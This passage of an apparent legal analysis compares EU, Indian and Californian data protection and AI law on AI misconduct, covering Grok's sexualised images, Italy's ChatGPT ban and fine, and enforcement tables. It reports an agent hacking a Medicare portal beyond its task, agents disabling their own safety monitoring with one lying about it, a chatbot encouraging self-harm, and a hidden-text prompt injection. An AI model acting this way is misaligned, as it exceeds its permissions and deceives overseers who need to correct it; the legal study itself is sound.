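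The standard applies only when personal data are at risk. If the hidden text told the assistant to post fifty fake reviews of a hotel under invented names, the attack would exploit the same weakness, but the security duty would hardly apply. A would probably prevent both attacks with one repair, so people who are not data subjects would also benefit.

Indian law places the security duty on A alone. The measures in the rules include encryption, masking, access controls, logging and backups, according to King Stubb & Kasiva. Encryption would not stop this attack, because the assistant has permission to read the mail. Access controls might stop it if A applied them to the assistant's tools as well as to its own staff.

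It is less clear whether Article 25 also requires a model that its developer can correct. Olejnik alleges in his Polish complaint that ChatGPT breaches the article's duty of data protection by design. A company that knows people can demand corrections, and still builds a product in which it cannot make them, seems to have made the mistake Article 25 is meant to prevent. But the article refers to the state of the art, and no developer can reliably edit single facts about people in a large model. Taken to its logical conclusion, Olejnik's argument would make every such model unlawful. A regulator is more likely to require the best available mixture of filters, search and admissions of ignorance. The DPC could ask for these measures during its supervision before launch, which it says is aimed at data protection by design.

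### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. Ordinary pictures posted online were enough, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

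On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a formal inquiry into X's Irish company. The inquiry is examining whether X complied with the data protection principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, had a legal ground under Article 6, met its design duties under Article 25 and carried out the impact assessment that Article 35 requires. The Data Protection Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

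The inquiry is an unusually direct test of how data protection law applies to a model's output. The people in the images would have suffered the same harm even if X had trained Grok on lawful data and stored every photograph securely. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and so is a fake nude made from it, because it still shows her. X would need a legal ground for creating the image. It could hardly claim a legitimate interest that outweighs the woman's, and using her photograph to humiliate her is plainly unfair processing.

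X's best defence is probably that its users made the images and it only supplied a tool. This resembles the argument that A merely runs errands for its customer, but it is weaker here because X chose the model, decided which requests Grok would refuse, and let Grok publish the results on X's own platform. The household exemption would not cover images that users posted publicly, and it would not protect X in any case.

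Article 25 may be the most important part of the inquiry for other deployers. If the DPC finds that X should have built in a block on undressing real people, any company that offers image editing in Europe will have to consider what its model must refuse. A related question, under Article 35, is whether X assessed the risk before it released the feature. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the separate Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok, which may suggest that X had not thought hard about the risk.

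Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) note in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok’s sexualized images* that most of the European debate about Grok has concerned that act and the AI Act. Data protection law is limited here because a sexualised image of a child who does not exist may be a crime but is not personal data about anyone.

The DPC has got faster results on how X uses data than on what Grok produces. In November 2026, X confirmed that, at the DPC's request, it had stopped training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). An order about outputs takes more work because the DPC has to establish who is responsible for each image and which safeguards the law required.

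An Indian victim who had posted the original photograph publicly would also have to overcome the DPDPA's exclusion for public data. Her lawyer would have to argue that the altered image is new personal data, which she never published. That argument should succeed, but it would be an odd starting point for a case about a company that altered her photograph to show her undressed.

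## Fines, bans and court rulings against AI companies

When a European data protection authority finds a breach, it can fine the company, order it to change how it handles data, or ban the processing. Italy used all three powers against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Its March 2023 ban led OpenAI to make changes within a month. Italy also fined the company €15 million in 2024, but a court annulled the fine before OpenAI had paid any of it.

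### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 from the United States, with no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said at the time that the bug had also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

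On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a set of specified changes, and the service was back by 28 April.

OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check, as the Cross-Border Data Forum recounts. It also let people ask it to erase false information about them, though it said it could not correct such information. A child could pass the age check by lying, because users only had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's permission. Still, OpenAI made real changes to a very widely used product in under a month.

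### The €15 million fine

The Garante continued its investigation and formally accused OpenAI of breaches in January 2024. It adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The decision found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 bug;
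- failed to show that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it began;
- given people inadequate information about the processing;
- launched without a system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

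OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision and cancelled the guarantee. The judge examined only the first ground, that the Garante had no power to take the decision, and did not rule on any of the five breaches.

### The lead-authority rule

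Under the GDPR, each national authority normally acts on its own territory. When a company's processing affects people in several EU countries, Article 56 makes the regulator of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. The other regulators concerned can object to the draft, and the EDPB settles any disputes they cannot resolve. In 2021, for example, the EDPB required the Irish DPC to raise its proposed fine against WhatsApp significantly, and the final total was €225 million, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

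A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy banned ChatGPT. It had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, but registration alone does not create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. Ireland's DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after Italy's Garante formally accused OpenAI and more than eight months before the Garante fined it.

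The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case when a company acquires an establishment partway through. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it described as authoritative but non-binding guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante had adopted none by February 2024, so in the court's view it should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

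The Garante had sent Ireland the material on breaches it considered still in progress. It kept those it considered finished, such as the failure to report the bug, and argued that the law in force when OpenAI committed them gave it the power to punish them. It also pointed out that the EDPB had described its opinion as "mainly" about continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the law had not changed since the breaches, only where OpenAI was established.

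The judge's strongest reason was legal certainty. If a regulator's power depended on whether a breach was over, a court would have to examine the breach before deciding who could investigate it. A case about several breaches could also be split between two countries, as this one had been. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish. She also noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

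The court recognised three exceptions to the lead authority's role. A national authority can act on a purely local matter, take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, or take over a case that the lead authority declines. None of these exceptions applied to the November 2024 decision.

### Who can rule on ChatGPT's launch now

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) accept that the court took the case away from Italy but doubt that any other country's regulator gained power over it. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company being established in that authority's country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If so, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

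They use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show what this could lead to. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened one and obtained recognition a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that authority would lose its case on the Rome court's reasoning, and so would all the others. Any foreign company could likewise launch first and choose its regulator once the investigations became threatening.

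In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm describes the file as merely moving to another regulator and presumes that the DPC will deal with the alleged breaches. The EDPB's opinion gives this reading some support by stating that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, and it would be odd to transfer a case to a regulator that had no power to decide it.

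Christakis and Monga are probably right that the point is unsettled, and they suggest the CJEU may have to resolve it. Their worry is also reasonable in practice, whichever legal reading is correct, because an Italian court cannot oblige the DPC to pursue events from 2022 and 2023, and the DPC has many newer AI products to examine. The closest thing to a finding on the merits may be from Canada, where regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

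PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. There was no public report of an appeal by early December.

### Measures against other companies

Regulators have taken a range of measures against other AI companies, in Europe and elsewhere:

| Company | Authority and date | Duty at issue | Sanction | Status |
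|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika | Italy, February 2023 and April 2025 | Legal ground, privacy notice, age checks | Ban, then a €5 million fine | Fine announced; payment unclear. Italy opened a separate inquiry into the model's training in 2025 |
| Clearview AI, a face search engine | Italy, Greece and France, 2022; Netherlands, 2024 | Legal ground for scraping and analysing faces | Fines of €90.5 million in total, and orders to stop | Clearview denied that the GDPR applied to it; campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 |
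| DeepSeek | Italy, January 2025 | Adequate answers to questions about its data practices | Ban on processing Italian users' data | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | South Korea, February 2025 | Consent to transfers abroad, transparency | Downloads suspended at the regulator's request | Downloads resumed in April 2025 after changes |
| Character.AI | Italy, July 2026 | Privacy notice, DPIA, protection of minors | €158,000 fine | Fine announced; payment unclear |
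| Unnamed chatbot app | Belgium, November 2026 | Consent to training on sensitive chats, transparency | Reprimand and order to comply | Open to appeal until mid-December 2026 |
| Meta | Brazil, July 2024 | Legal ground for AI training, transparency, children's data | Training suspended, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of disobedience | Lifted in August 2024 after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier opt-out |
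| Scatter Lab, maker of the chatbot Iruda | South Korea, April 2021 | Consent to training on private messages | 103.3 million won, about $93,000 | Company relaunched Iruda in 2022 |

The Belgian order is the most informative of these about the law on training AI models. Users of an app for creating personalised chatbots complained that the company had trained its models on their conversations without a valid legal ground. The Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive ones (*L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, 17 November 2026).

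The company could rely on legitimate interests to train on ordinary conversations. The authority accepted that making a chatbot's replies more coherent was a legitimate aim, that the training was necessary to achieve it, and that users could reasonably expect their conversations to be used this way. It also took account of the company's safeguards. But training on conversations that contained special category data required explicit consent, which the company did not have.

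The company has four months to fix two failings, after which it must pay €1,000 a day for each one that remains. It could ask users for explicit consent, or try to filter out sensitive conversations and train on the rest. Filtering is hard because someone can reveal an illness without naming it, for instance by asking how to tell her children why she will lose her hair. If other regulators follow Belgium, companies will have fairly broad permission to train on what their users type, as long as they can filter out sensitive conversations like this one.

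The fine against Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, was much more modest, at €158,000. The news agency Radiocor reported that its operator had been late in completing its DPIA and appointing an EU representative, and that the Garante had also found problems with its privacy notice and its safeguards for minors. The fine is a rare example of a sanction connected with an impact assessment for a chatbot, but the amount is hardly enough to make a large AI company change its plans.

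Luka, Clearview, DeepSeek and Character.AI had no lead authority when these European regulators acted, which is partly why Italy could act against all four. Other regulators mostly have to work through the DPC to act against the larger American companies. The Rome judgment gives companies without an EU establishment another reason to open one during an investigation.

The Garante can also avoid the lead-authority rule by enforcing Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code, which requires informed consent before a company accesses information on someone's phone. The article implements a separate EU directive on electronic communications, to which the rule does not apply. In November 2026, the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million for breaching Article 122, as Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports. Facebook's Android app had accessed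 photos, videos and related data on users' phones to suggest what they might post.

Article 122 could matter for AI assistants that run on a phone, although the case was not about AI. If A's app searched a customer's photo gallery for a picture of a restaurant receipt, it would need her informed consent even if the picture never left her phone. Any national regulator with a similar law could enforce that requirement itself. The article would not cover emails on a server, which A's software reads without accessing the phone.

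### Fines announced, upheld and paid

Press reports often give the total fines that regulators have announced, but courts annul some of these fines and companies pay only some of the rest. The announced total includes OpenAI's €15 million fine, which a court annulled, and the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. A Luxembourg court annulled the Amazon fine in March 2026, within days of the OpenAI judgment. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The regulator can reconsider the case.

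According to noyb, which campaigns against the approach of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), big technology firms have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has imposed on them. noyb used the figure in September 2025 to criticise the appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as one of Ireland's data protection commissioners. The figure reflects delay as well as weak enforcement, because under Irish law the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or rejected the company's appeal, and most of the large fines are still before the courts.

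PPC Land reports that nearly 40% of GDPR fines have collapsed, but that figure includes fines that companies are still contesting. It comes from data compiled by a firm called Alliance Risk, which counted €7.1 billion in fines announced since May 2018 and about €2.8 billion that courts had annulled or companies were contesting. Meta, for example, is appealing its €1.2 billion fine for transferring data to the United States and may yet have to pay all of it. Companies have not necessarily paid the other €4.3 billion.

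PPC Land also cites EDPB data showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. This figure is a poor estimate of the risk of a fine for a frontier AI company, because the cases include many minor complaints that a regulator can settle with a letter.

The most useful figure on payment comes from Italy, where the Garante collected over €37 million in 2025, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2026). It adopted 506 corrective measures and sanctions that year. The €37 million covers cases ranging from nuisance telephone marketing to medical records, so it does not show how much AI companies paid. The fine the Garante has now announced against Meta is more than twenty times that amount, and Meta can challenge it in court.

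Generative AI accounts for very little of the data protection fines imposed in Europe. Fines across Europe totalled €1.15 billion in 2025, according to the EDPB. Ireland imposed about €531 million of that, nearly all of it on TikTok for data transfers. Luka's and Character.AI's fines together equal about 1% of the Irish total.

### India's empty Data Protection Board

India has not sanctioned any AI company under the DPDPA. It cannot do so now because the main duties do not start until May 2027 and the Data Protection Board, which Chaudhary called absent in August 2026, still has no members.

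The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board of India on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days. An official told the Hindustan Times, "As of November 14, the appointments had not been finalised" (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). That same day the government announced that companies could apply to register as consent managers (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Under the rules they apply to the Board, which had nobody in office to decide on their applications.

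The government has about five months to fill the posts before the main duties begin. Even if it does, the new members will need procedures and staff, including someone who can examine a language model. Companies planning for May 2027 therefore have no past decisions to show how strictly the Board will interpret the Act.

### Maximum penalties for a large company

Suppose B has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year. Its maximum penalty depends on the statute and on the duty it breaches:

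| Law and breach | Maximum | For B |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: processing without a legal ground | 4% of turnover | $800 million |
| GDPR: inadequate security under Article 32 | 2% of turnover | $400 million |
| AI Act: breach of the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | $600 million |
| DPDPA: inadequate security | 250 crore rupees | About $30 million |
| DPDPA: processing without consent or a listed use | 50 crore rupees | About $6 million |

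The European laws also set a minimum level in euros for the maximum fine, which matters only for smaller companies. The AI Act penalty applies to B as the provider of a general-purpose model and would not apply to A, which only builds on that model.

India's maximum penalties are fixed sums, so they burden a startup far more than a frontier developer. The highest, $30 million, would be 0.15% of B's turnover but would bankrupt A, whose turnover is perhaps $10 million. However, the Board must consider whether a penalty is proportionate.

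The two data protection laws also penalise these breaches differently. The DPDPA's highest penalty is for poor security, and its penalty for using data without permission is much lower. If B trained a model on Indian users' chats without their consent, it would risk a fine of at most about $6 million, which a company of its size could treat as a modest cost of acquiring training data. Under the GDPR, training without a legal ground falls in the highest band of fines.

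### Whether orders achieved more than fines

A maximum fine deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to pay an amount close to it. Suppose B would gain $100 million by training on its users' chats a year early, and thinks it has a 5% chance of eventually paying the full $800 million. Its expected loss would be $40 million, several years from now, so the fine would not stop B if it cared only about money. With a 20% chance, the expected loss would be $160 million, and B would have reason to wait.

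An order to suspend a service puts pressure on a company faster than a fine does. If a fifth of B's turnover came from the EU, a suspension there would cost it about $11 million a day, or $330 million a month. The estimate is rough because some customers would pay for the month anyway and others might never return. This pressure helps explain why OpenAI negotiated with the Garante within days in 2023 and then spent more than a year fighting the fine in court.

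So far, orders have worked better than fines. Italy's ban on ChatGPT led to changes within a month, Brazil's order to Meta within two, and South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's downloads in about ten weeks. The DPC obtained Meta's pause in Europe and X's commitment on Grok training without fining either company. The only fine for launching a generative AI product came nineteen months after Italy's ban, and a court later annulled it. The annulment did not undo OpenAI's 2023 changes, because OpenAI had not challenged the orders that led to them.

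The threat of a fine may still have contributed to these results. Companies negotiate partly because they know what the regulator could do next, and we can't observe how the same talks would have gone without that power. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the investigations of 2023 with pushing OpenAI and other AI companies to appoint data protection officers and set up in Europe. OpenAI's presence in Ireland gave Europeans a nearby company to complain to, but it was also the reason the Italian fine failed.

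Orders work badly against companies that do not need the regulator's market. Clearview sells mainly to American police forces, and European regulators have found it very hard to collect fines from the company or verify what it has deleted. Italy's ban on DeepSeek has kept the company from operating its own service there normally, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an Italian firm can download a model and run it on its own servers. The ban would not apply to that firm, which would be a controller with its own duties.

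An order also doesn't guarantee lasting compliance. The Garante still found faults in Replika's age checks two years after banning it. Urgent measures under Article 66 last three months at most, so a national authority that is not the lead authority can use them to stop a product temporarily but must persuade other authorities to act if it wants a permanent result. A ban also cuts off people who use the product lawfully, as happened in April 2023 to Italians who had come to rely on ChatGPT.

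For India, this suggests that the Board's power to give directions may matter more than its penalties. The Board can issue interim orders during an inquiry, after hearing the company. If it has penalised a company at least twice, it can also advise the government to block public access to the company's service. This is slower than the Italian ban, but for a company of B's size, losing the Indian market would be a far greater threat than a $30 million penalty.

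Most orders against AI companies have concerned notices, opt-outs, age checks and training data. In 2025 the Italian regulator, the Garante, went further by provisionally restricting the operator of the app Clothoff from processing personal data. Clothoff generates fake nude images from photographs of clothed people, so the order prohibits the model's output, not only a way of collecting data. But the operator is in the British Virgin Islands, where the Garante has little power to enforce the order.

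## AI-specific duties and the model behaviour that data protection law misses

AI-specific laws restrict outputs like Clothoff's more often than data protection law does, because they apply to what a system does or could do, whether or not it processes personal data. In principle, they could cover the fake hotel reviews, the extra concert tickets and the instructions for making a toxic gas. But the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly deal with a short list of uses and with very large dangers, so they usually don't cover everyday misconduct by an assistant.

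### Bans and duties in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, starting with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

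A company can breach the Article 5 ban without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban also covers techniques that have that effect. But the same clause refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is debatable whether it covers a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A's hidden commission on the flowers would probably be lawful under Article 5, since paying $10 too much for a bouquet is not significant harm.

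The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could cover a companion chatbot that exploits a fifteen-year-old's fear of being alone. A lonely adult would have a weaker case, because loneliness is not one of the listed grounds for vulnerability.

In July 2026 the EU's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a ban to the Act on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. In a future case like Grok's, a regulator could rely on the ban without working out whose personal data the company had processed. The ban probably also covers sexualised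 images of children who do not exist, which the GDPR does not.

Article 26 of the AI Act binds what the Act calls deployers of high-risk systems, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, use suitable input data, keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor how it performs. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. None of these duties binds A, because its assistant is not high-risk and A is the assistant's provider.

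Article 50 covers far more products. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. If A's assistant corresponds with the friend directly, A may have to tell him he is dealing with software.

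Article 55 comes closest to regulating how a frontier model behaves. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. B would have to evaluate its model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, and protect the model from theft. It would also have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

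- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

### Dates after the AI Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left most of the others on schedule. Paul, Weiss and the Slovenian regulator AKOS list the new dates, which combine with the original ones as follows:

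| Duty | Who owes it | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerabilities (Article 5) | Anyone who sells or uses the system | 2 February 2025 |
| No generation of child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images (Article 5) | Anyone who sells or uses the system | 2 December 2026 |
| Monitoring, logs and human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 26) | AI Act deployers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
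| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking synthetic content (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Testing for systemic risk and reporting incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

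The Omnibus also relaxed one limit in data protection law by allowing AI Act deployers to process special category data to detect and correct bias, which only providers could do before. For example, a bank could use data about applicants' ethnicity to check whether its scoring tool discriminates, provided that no other data would work and no outsider gets access.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and require changes. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can impose fines. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission had proposed that the office also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as B would if it sold the assistant directly.

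The Commission has started with requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

### SB 53 and India's guidelines

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 sets no standard that models must meet, so a company can comply by following a lax framework.

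All developers above the threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, so California was among the first to follow.

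India has no comparable statute. In November 2025 its IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which set out seven principles, including accountability and putting people first. The guidelines conclude that existing laws can handle most AI risks for now. They recommend a national database of AI incidents, a group to coordinate work across ministries, and voluntary commitments from industry. They treat the application of the DPDPA's public data exclusion to AI training as unsettled.

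A company does not break the law by ignoring the guidelines. Indian victims of an AI system's misconduct must therefore rely on general law, such as criminal and consumer law, and, from May 2027, on the DPDPA's main duties.

### Six cases under both kinds of law

The table applies both kinds of law to six kinds of misconduct. It uses EU law unless it names another jurisdiction.

| Case | Whose personal data | Data protection duty | AI-specific duty |
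|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | The user's | The deployer must treat him fairly and assess the risk; in India it must protect the well-being of a child | The bans in Article 5 may apply; the model's provider must report serious harm |
| An assistant emails private data to a stranger | The customer's and her correspondents' | The deployer must keep the data secure and report the breach | Little, unless the leak counts as a serious incident |
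| An agent breaches a government data portal | Nobody's, if it reads only statistics | None for the agent's developer | The developer must assess the risk; its duty to report is doubtful |
| An agent weakens its developer's monitoring | Possibly the developer's staff | Very little | The developer must assess the risk of losing control; in California it may have to report |
| A model helps with a cyberattack | The attacker's, and those of people in the stolen records | The organisation attacked must have adequate security | The model's provider must test for the risk and reduce it |
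| A model used only inside a laboratory misbehaves | Depends on what the model reaches | All the usual duties, if the model reaches personal data and the GDPR applies | Disputed in the EU; in California the developer must summarise internal risks |

### A chatbot encourages self-harm

Suppose a man with severe depression spends several weeks telling a chatbot that he wants to hurt himself. The chatbot remembers what he has said, agrees that he is a burden on his family and discourages him from calling his sister. He then injures himself badly.

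His messages are health data, and the deployer is their controller. Using what he confided to make his condition worse is unfair under Article 5 of the GDPR, and a competent DPIA would have covered the danger. As with a child, the deployer has a better defence if the chatbot would have given the same replies to a new user.

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may apply, since a long-term mental illness can count as a disability. But the deployer could argue that the chatbot agrees with all users and was not exploiting this user's illness.

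The duty to report may also fail if company A runs the chatbot on company B's model. A receives the complaint from the man's family, but only B has to report serious incidents under Article 55. B may never hear about the injury unless its contract requires A to pass on such complaints.

SB 53 does not help because it deals with far larger disasters, but another Californian law, SB 243, fits the case better. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Because it covers one type of product and one danger, it can specify what the operator must do, which the broader statutes do not.

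### An assistant emails private data to a stranger

Data protection law works best when an assistant leaks private messages. Suppose A's assistant misreads an address and sends a customer's medical letters to a stranger. Under the GDPR, A must show that its security was appropriate and normally has to report the breach to the regulator. If the leak poses a high risk to the customer, A must also tell her. She can claim compensation. In India, A would have to notify the Data Protection Board and everyone affected.

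AI law adds little. A's assistant is not high-risk, so A has no duty under the AI Act to monitor it or report the leak. The definition of a serious incident, read literally, might include the leak, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Lawmakers probably did not want B to report every misdirected email to the AI Office, but they are more likely to have wanted it to report a flaw in its model that leaked thousands of mailboxes.

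### An agent breaches a government data portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

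OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs of its agents. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency did not notice the email until the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names.

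If the same thing happened to a European portal, the GDPR would probably impose no duty on the agent's developer, because statistics about large groups are not personal data. If the agent had opened patients' records instead, the developer would have been processing health data without a legal ground, and the agency would have had to report a data breach. The agent could have behaved the same way in both cases, so whether data protection law applied would depend on which files were on the server.

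AI law does not clearly require a report either, because reading the statistics caused no deaths and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which might cover a similar intrusion in Europe, but the Code is voluntary. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

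Australia is planning a law that would cover such breaches. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that personal data were exposed or that anyone at the company intended the breach.

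### An agent weakens its developer's monitoring

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

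Data protection law provides almost no safeguard against the disabling of agent monitoring. It could apply if the monitoring protected personal data, since disabling it would then weaken security. But the law can also give a company a reason to monitor less, because logs of what agents do for employees are personal data about those employees, and the company has to justify collecting them and limit how long it keeps them.

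The AI Act gives this problem more weight. The Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an agent evades monitoring, that is evidence about the risk of loss of control, so the developer should reassess it. But if the monitoring failure caused no harm, the developer has no serious incident to report.

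SB 53 has a provision written for this situation. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This applies even if no one is hurt. The provision might still not cover an agent that openly misread its instructions and lied only afterwards, because it did not use deception to get around the monitoring. A developer could also conclude that an agent's mistake on a coding task did not increase catastrophic risk.

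### A model helps with a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal uses B's model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Under the GDPR, the hospital has to prove that its security was appropriate and report the breach. The criminal has no legal ground for processing the records, but a data protection fine is unlikely to deter him.

If B sold the service directly to the criminal, it is a controller for his account and prompts. It owes him security and transparency, and it needs a legal ground to scan his prompts for signs of an attack, which legitimate interests can probably provide. The GDPR does not require B to make its model refuse to help with the attack. If the model ran the attack as an agent and patient records passed through B's servers, B would also be handling those records, but its duty would be to protect the copies it held, which would not have stopped the attack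 on the hospital.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, B must assess how much its model helps attackers and reduce the risk to an acceptable level, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, or limiting its most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. SB 53 requires similar work, but only for catastrophes, and a single attack on a hospital might fall below its thresholds. The AI Act adds most to data protection law in this case, although careful testing may still miss a method that an attacker later discovers.

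### A model used only inside a laboratory misbehaves

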